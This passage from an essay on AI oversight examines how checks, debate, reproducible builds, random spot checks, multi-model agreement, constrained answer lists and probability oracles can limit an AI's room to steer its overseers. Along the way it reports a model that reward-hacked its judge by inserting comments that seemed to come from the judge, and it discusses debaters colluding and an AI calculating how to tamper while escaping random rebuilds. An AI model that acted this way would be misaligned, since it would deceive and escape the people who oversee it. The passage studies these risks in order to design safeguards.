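More attempts could even make the outcome worse. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and charged a penalty for each wrong program that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. A model usually solves the easy problems within a few attempts, which leaves the hard ones, where a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts for a weak model was zero. The models in the study are now old, but the limit on accuracy applies to any model whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers.

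*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that most studies of this method assume an accurate verifier, which is rarely available. Tests can miss unusual inputs, and automatic checkers for mathematics problems often recognise only some valid answers. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) varies the strength of the verifier, from one that accepts everything to artificial ones that reject about 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. If a model is right 5% of the time, even the strongest of these verifiers would leave only about 17% of accepted programs correct, assuming it accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

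AI judges have a similar weakness. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge answers. For the three best judges, about 60 to 65% of mistakes involved accepting a wrong answer. An overseer worried about steering would prefer that judges mistakenly reject correct answers, since an honest answerer can try again.

Giving a model more computing time to judge answers helps only up to a point. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested how well an open model with 20 billion parameters chose among its own answers. On programming problems, two existing methods of choosing stopped improving as the computing budget grew. On competition mathematics, the model remained significantly less accurate than a perfect judge, which would pick a correct answer whenever there was one. Better methods can narrow the gap. With 128 candidate answers per mathematics problem,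 one method beat an earlier one by 8 percentage points at its best.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested whether choosing among candidate answers is easier for a model than answering directly, using questions about videos. The same model was slightly more accurate when answering directly on one test but more accurate when choosing on another, so checking can be easier or harder than generating for the same judge, depending on the questions. A weaker model judging its own answers picked the most common one about 95% of the time, so it did little more than count votes, using more computation. Even with the strongest judge, accuracy was about 17 points below what a perfect judge could have achieved with the same candidates.

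These experiments can measure the gap because every question has a known answer. A company choosing among 128 strategies has no perfect judge to compare its choice with, so it can't measure its own gap.

### Debate between AIs

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 having two AIs argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may not need to find them alone. The proposal assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

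A debate between two AIs can save the judge work. Suppose one AI claims that 1,024 receipts add up to £50,100, and the other says this is wrong. The first must then give a total for each half of the receipts, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to £50,100. If the original claim is wrong, at least one of these totals is wrong too, and the second AI says which. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single receipt. The judge has done ten additions and reads one receipt, instead of adding up all 1,024.

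*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a much more general result from the 2018 proposal. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with only polynomial time can get correct answers to every question in PSPACE, the same large class that interactive proofs cover. In practice, the second AI must be able to find the false total and inclined to expose it, and the judge must get the last step right. If the two AIs collude, the judge may never learn of the mistake.

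The dispute over the doctor's summary can't be narrowed down to one receipt, because it is about how much the omitted studies matter. Debate could still remove the AI's choice if the judge had stable preferences. One AI would propose a selection of studies, and the other would try to find one the judge preferred. If the judge ranked all 792 selections consistently, with no ties, only the top one would be unbeatable, so the first AI would have to propose it to win. The judge's preferences would then act as the rule that designates an answer. But the scheme fails if the debaters can change those preferences.

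Recent evidence suggests that rhetorical tactics can sway people who judge AI arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used detective stories with known solutions. One AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had to stick to the story's facts but could interpret them differently. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic, such as longer speeches, technical jargon or faulty logic. Each of 369 people judged one debate, and the tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may show a smaller effect.

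Speaking order also mattered. People found the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. An overseer can randomize the order, which stops the debaters from exploiting it but doesn't make the judge more accurate. Only 30% of participants identified the side that had used a tactic. Those who did were less likely than the others to agree with that side, so training judges to spot manipulation might help.

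Debate seems to help people more than a single adviser does. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while reading a single AI's argument for one of the statements brought no improvement. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a gain of 6.9% from debate on disputed factual claims, including claims about COVID-19, and no overall benefit from a single adviser.

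The debates that Carro and colleagues used were at most about 600 words long, so judging one takes only a few minutes. But the judges chose the false statement 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by how confident they were, raised accuracy to 65.3%, which is still far below the reliability needed in the earlier calculations when correct answers are rare.

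Carro and colleagues got mixed results when AI models judged the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. In panels of seven judges that were all copies of one model, a judge in the minority was about twice as likely to give up a correct answer during discussion as an incorrect one. When the panel mixed models, judges in the minority were more likely to move towards the correct answer.

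Debate may also lose some of its value as AI systems become more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in ability. But success rates fell in all four games as the supervised system grew stronger.

The experiments so far used AIs that had not learned to win a particular judge's approval. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a model trained on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the model presented a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge. For example, it inserted comments that seemed to come from the judge, and by 60% of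 the way through training it did this in almost every solution.

In the other version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution and earned a reward when the judge rejected that solution. The judge stayed much more reliable, and accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. This is the best evidence so far that debate can protect a check from an AI that is learning to exploit it.

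Without a length limit, the critic also learned to win almost every time by writing long criticisms that swayed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, the critic often objected to minor ambiguities in the problem. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first AI reply made the weakened judge more reliable.

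The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Confirming a flaw in the solution's argument did not show whether it was, because a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. The judge might therefore need to solve the problem itself even after confirming the flaw. Christiano's point that a flaw is easy to confirm does not cover this case.

Kenton and colleagues could see the model exploiting its judge because they had an answer key, which they didn't use for training in either version. They expect debate to matter most for tasks without an answer key, such as summarising long documents or weighing conflicting values, and warn that judges may find it much harder in those tasks to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. If a model learned to write summaries that pleased the judge but misled the reader, its reward would still rise, and researchers would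 have no accuracy score to show them the problem.

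## Removing choice when checking is not cheaper than generating

Rerunning a language model on fixed hardware and software takes as much computation as the original run, but it leaves whoever ran the model no choice of output. If the same is true of other tasks, removing choice doesn't always require a check that takes less work than generating the answer, though something else has to serve the same purpose.

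### Rebuilding software

People usually install a program as a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from the program's source code. Anyone can read the source code of free software, but whoever compiles it could add something to the binary that isn't in the source. Another person can check for this by compiling the same source and comparing the two binaries. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy.

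Checking a binary this way takes a complete build, which is the same work that produced it. The builder still has no choice of binary, because only one will match.

Developers have to remove sources of variation from a build before only one binary is possible. Ordinary builds often record the time and the names of the builder's folders, and a build that runs several jobs at once may write their output in a different order each time. A builder who could set the recorded time to any second of one day could make 86,400 different binaries, which is about 16 bits of choice. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), the developers of the programming language Go had to remove ten such sources of variation from its tools.

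Gevers announced in *bits from the release team* (May 2026) that Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had started to block new packages from its next release if they could not be reproduced, with some exceptions. More than 98% of builds for that release were already reproducible, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*. Software that nobody has prepared for this is reproducible much less often. Oreofe Solarin studied 2,000 projects with instructions for building a Docker image, a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run (summarised in the Reproducible Builds report for February 2026). Only 56% produced any image, and only 2.7% of those produced the same one twice without changes to the build set-up.

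The overseer also has to decide who chooses the build environment. Debian's rebuilders use the environment that the original builder recorded, because they want to reproduce the binaries that people install. If 1,024 acceptable environments would each give a different binary, the original builder could pick the one it preferred, record it honestly and still pass every rebuild. That would leave the builder 10 bits of choice. A test that varied the environment would reveal that the binary depends on it.

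A matching rebuild doesn't show that a binary is safe. Muto and Suzaki, whose paper appears in the Reproducible Builds (2026) report for June, point out that rebuilding may reproduce a compromised build without anyone noticing, for example if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler. Rebuilding also removes choice only from the step between source code and binary, so an AI that wrote the source code keeps whatever choice the specification left it.

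### Sharing the work and checking at random

An overseer who rebuilds every program alone saves nothing by delegating, but many people can rely on the same check. If a program takes an hour to build and 100,000 people install it, three independent rebuilds take about a tenth of a second of computing per person. The Reproducible Builds (2025) report for November announced a tool, repro-threshold, that lets Debian users install a package only if enough of the rebuilders they trust have confirmed it. These users do no checking themselves, but they have to trust that the rebuilders are honest and independent.

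An overseer with nobody to share the work can redo a random part of it. Suppose an AI compiles 1,000 programs, and the overseer rebuilds each one with probability c, choosing which only after the AI has delivered them all. If the AI has tampered with m programs, the overseer catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − c)ᵐ.

| Chance of rebuilding each program | Average number of rebuilds | Caught if 1 is altered | Caught if 10 are altered | Caught if 50 are altered |
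|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 50 | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 200 | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

Random checks therefore take a small share of the total work and are good at catching an AI that tampers often, but they are poor at catching one that needs to alter only one program. Rebuilding 5% of the programs would miss that program 19 times in 20, so the overseer would have to rely on deterrence. If one undetected change is worth 1 unit to the AI, the penalty for getting caught must exceed 19 units to give tampering a negative expected value. As Christiano's scheme showed, an overseer can't be sure that an AI will respond to such a threat.

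Unlike Armstrong's random tests, random rebuilds can also catch an AI that steers without giving a false answer, because any departure from the single expected binary counts as an error. This advantage depends on the rule that fixes the binary, because if two honest builds could differ, a mismatch would not prove that anything was wrong.

### When independent answerers agree

Asking two AIs the same question takes about twice as much compute as asking one, and comparing short answers takes almost none. The overseer never tests whether either answer is correct. Agreement between the answers can replace that test only if the question has one expected answer and the AIs don't make the same mistakes.

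If a question has several correct answers, two AIs that agree may only share a habit. Asked for a prime between 10 and 40, both might say 37 every time. If training has biased both towards the same investment fund, both will recommend it, and the overseer will mistake their shared bias for confirmation.

Shared mistakes matter even when there is only one correct answer. Suppose two AIs each get 10% of a set of four-option questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent and they pick wrong options at random, about one in 244 of the answers they agree on is wrong. If they fail on the same questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of them, one in 16 of the answers they agree on is wrong.

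Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical systems reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the versions would fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases.

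Every version was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers made the same mistake without any contact with each other. For example, several compared angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers.

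Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one set of four-option questions, where picking wrong options at random would give 33%. On another set, the average was 42% across 349 models, where random picking would give about 13%. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

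The comparison with random guessing exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong options are so tempting that even unrelated models would choose them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and scored each pair of models, where 0 means no more shared failure than expected and 1 means the most possible.

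Tieman and Markou also estimated how alike the models were from their answers to unrelated, open-ended questions. They used a file-compression program, which saves more space on two texts together when the texts have similar patterns, and corrected for how often each character appeared. Shared failure averaged 0.167 for the pairs most alike by this measure and 0.086 for the least alike. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning made almost no difference, with averages of 0.141 and 0.139. An overseer could use the compression test to pick a better panel, but even the least similar models shared more failures than expected. Tieman and Markou also subtracted the failures caused by tempting wrong options, which still matter to an overseer because a wrong answer that fools every model does the same damage whatever the reason.

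Confidence doesn't seem to help identify mistakes that models share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed on six of 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. The test was small and exploratory, and the amount of agreement on wrong answers was not statistically significant.

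Voting can even be less accurate than asking one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on about 98% of questions. At least one of the 15 models tested was right on 98.4% of the questions, but an overseer without an answer key couldn't have told which one.

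These models had no reason to deceive anyone. Models that wanted to steer the overseer might also coordinate, like the instances in Christiano's scheme.

### A fixed list of answers

An overseer can also limit an AI's choice without removing it. If a program releases an answer only when it is one of k options on the overseer's list, the AI has at most log₂ k bits of choice per question. This works even if nobody knows which option is correct. The program also has to hold every reply until a fixed time and replace silence with one of the listed options. If silence is allowed, a yes-or-no question has three possible outcomes instead of two, which raises the limit from 1 bit to about 1.58.

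A hospital might ask an AI to sort 200 scans into "urgent", "routine" and "clear". The AI has at most 200 × log₂ 3, or about 317, bits of choice. Writing a 3,000-character report on each scan would give it up to 4.8 million bits in total, which could include arguments aimed at the reader. The labels leave no room for arguments, but the AI could still label a tumour "clear". The limit applies equally to true and false answers, so unlike the proof checker in Yudkowsky's one-bit device, it does not make the answers correct.

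The hospital could have a radiologist reread a random sample of the scans, as the overseer did with the software builds. But radiologists sometimes disagree about a scan, so one mismatch would be weaker evidence of tampering than a binary that differs from the expected one.

The overseer has to write the list of options, because an AI that writes it can still choose what goes on it. If an AI may offer a doctor any four of 1,000 treatments, it can choose among about 41 billion lists, or 35 bits of choice, before the doctor chooses.

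### One probability for each question

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the AI safety organisation LawZero, has proposed a system called the Scientist AI that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the proposal, argues that the system must have only one valid probability for each question, because several equally correct answers would leave a hidden agent inside the system free to influence the world by choosing among them.

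A coin shows how a probability can have only one correct value. Someone draws the coin from a box in which three coins out of four are fair and the fourth has heads on both sides, and it lands heads three times in a row. The probability of drawing a fair coin and then getting three heads is 3/4 × 1/8 = 3/32. For the two-headed coin it is 1/4 × 1 = 8/32. The coin is therefore two-headed with probability 8/11, and the next toss lands heads with probability

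8/11 + 3/11 × 1/2 = 19/22, or about 86%.

Anyone who accepts this description of the box and the tosses has to give the same number. For the Scientist AI, the contents of the box correspond to a prior and the tosses to the data. The prior is the weight each theory of the world gets before the system sees any data, and shorter theories get more weight. Together, the prior and the data fix one probability for any question, just as a rule stated in advance fixes a canonical answer.

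The overseer has to choose this rule, as with any rule of its kind. If half the coins in the box had been two-headed, the answer would have been about 94%. The length of a theory depends on the language it is written in, so whoever chooses that language influences the prior.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* identifies one exception to the rule that each question has one answer. A conditional probability is a fraction, and if a question assumes something impossible, the fraction is zero divided by zero. An example is "How likely is heads, given that the coin is two-headed and has just landed tails?" Any number would satisfy the training objective, so the system could choose freely. The paper proposes asking only questions whose assumptions are consistent, but checking consistency can be hard, because for assumptions written as logical formulas it is again the satisfiability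 problem.

A more serious objection is that nobody can calculate the exact probability for most useful questions. With 100 relevant yes-or-no facts that the question doesn't mention, the calculation would have to add up as many as 2¹⁰⁰ cases. The proposal is therefore to train a neural network to approximate the probability. The training objective has a single best solution, and the network should get closer to it with more computing power, but no real network will reach it.

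The overseer then has to accept some error without knowing how large it is. If the network reports probabilities to a tenth of a percentage point and the overseer can't detect errors of up to one point either way, 21 numbers would pass, which leaves about 4.4 bits of choice. Even a small error can matter a lot near a threshold. An overseer who blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm would allow one that the network rated at 0.9%, even if the exact figure was 1.2%. The proposal is to estimate the network's error and set a stricter threshold to allow for it. That should help with small errors, but it will also block some safe actions.

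The estimate of the error may also be wrong. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, considers missing a plausible theory the most dangerous mistake. Sampling theories from the network won't reveal the gap, because the network almost never produces a theory to which it assigns a very low probability. If it left out two-headed coins, it would give 50% for the next toss instead of 86%, and every theory it produced would involve a fair coin. Bengio suggests searching more widely and including every theory people have already written down. The network might then miss only theories that people have missed too. That would be a real improvement, but it wouldn't test whether a particular number is right.

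Comparing forecasts with events can't replace such a test. One event can't show whether its probability was 70% or 75%, and telling the two apart with reasonable confidence takes about 340 similar forecasts. Nobody can wait for hundreds of outcomes when the events are the catastrophes that worry Bengio most. Even with enough outcomes, different forecasts can match the observed frequencies equally well, which leaves room for choice. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, a forecaster who says "70%" every morning will match them perfectly, and so will one who correctly says "100%" on wet days and "0%" on dry ones.

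The case for the Scientist AI therefore also depends on the claim that its errors won't serve a purpose. *The Scientist AI*, a later account from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls the relevant property consequence invariance, which means that training must never reward or penalise the system for what happens in the world as a result of its estimates, so that it can't teach the system to prefer some outcomes over others. If this works, the system could still make undetectable errors, but they would not systematically favour any goal, which would remove much of the danger of steering. The overseer would still be relying on the training process rather than checking the answer, and LawZero is still building and testing the system.

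### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even an exact probability may not be the only correct one if publishing it changes what happens. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, gives the example of a trusted oracle that would be right whether it predicted a rise or a fall in the stock market, because its prediction would move the market in that direction.

The same can happen with probabilities. Let f(p) be the probability that an event will happen if the oracle publishes the forecast p. The forecast is accurate when

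f(p) = p.

Imagine a bank whose customers rush to withdraw their money if the oracle gives it more than a 50% chance of failing. The bank fails with probability 80% if they do and 30% if they don't. Both 80% and 30% are therefore accurate forecasts, so the oracle has one bit of choice.

Checking the forecasts doesn't remove this choice, however easy the check is. Suppose there are 100 such banks. If the oracle publishes an 80% chance of failure for each, about 80 will fail, and if it publishes 30%, about 30 will. A reviewer who compared the forecasts with the results would find the oracle's record excellent either way, even though its choice determined whether about 50 banks failed.

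Rewarding accuracy can push the oracle towards the worse forecast. A common scoring rule takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. In this example, the average score is higher for a forecast of 80% (about −0.50) than for 30% (about −0.61), because the outcome is more predictable when more banks fail. Hudson and Treutlein make this point with the same two probabilities. They add that an oracle that simply reported its honest estimate would not prefer either forecast, but something would still have to break the tie.

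The overseer could supply the tiebreaker. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the self-consistent forecast that is least committal about the future. For the bank this would be 30%, since it is closer to 50% than 80% is. But this is a canonical answer, and confirming it takes a designation check. To be sure that no other accurate forecast was closer to 50%, the overseer would have to know how customers would react to every forecast the oracle might have published.

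The counterfactual oracle described at the beginning avoids the problem by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer. That question has one answer, which for the bank is 30% if customers who see no forecast stay calm. Hudson and Treutlein show how the problem can return when there are several such oracles, because each ignores the effect of its own forecast but takes the others' forecasts into account. If each of two oracles predicts that the other will publish 80%, its own best forecast is also 80%. They could equally well settle on 30%. An overseer who consulted both would find that they agreed and that their forecast came true, but could not conclude from this that it was the only correct one.

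Hudson and Treutlein would prefer an oracle that ignores every way its forecast could influence the world, since it would then have only one valid forecast to give. They don't know how to train one reliably. A commenter argued that oracles would ignore their effects on later questions by default. Hudson and Treutlein thought this more likely than not, but replied that nothing in the training encourages it and that nobody can yet test for it.

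Fornasiere and colleagues instead propose asking the system what would happen if it gave various answers. For the bank, the overseer would learn that a forecast of 30% leads to a 30% chance of failure and a forecast of 80% to an 80% chance. Each of these questions has one correct answer, and the overseer, not the AI, then decides which forecast to publish. They acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem. If there were many similar banks, the overseer could test the answers by publishing different forecasts at random, though this would cause some failures. With a single bank, the overseer can publish only one forecast and will never find out what would have happened under the other.
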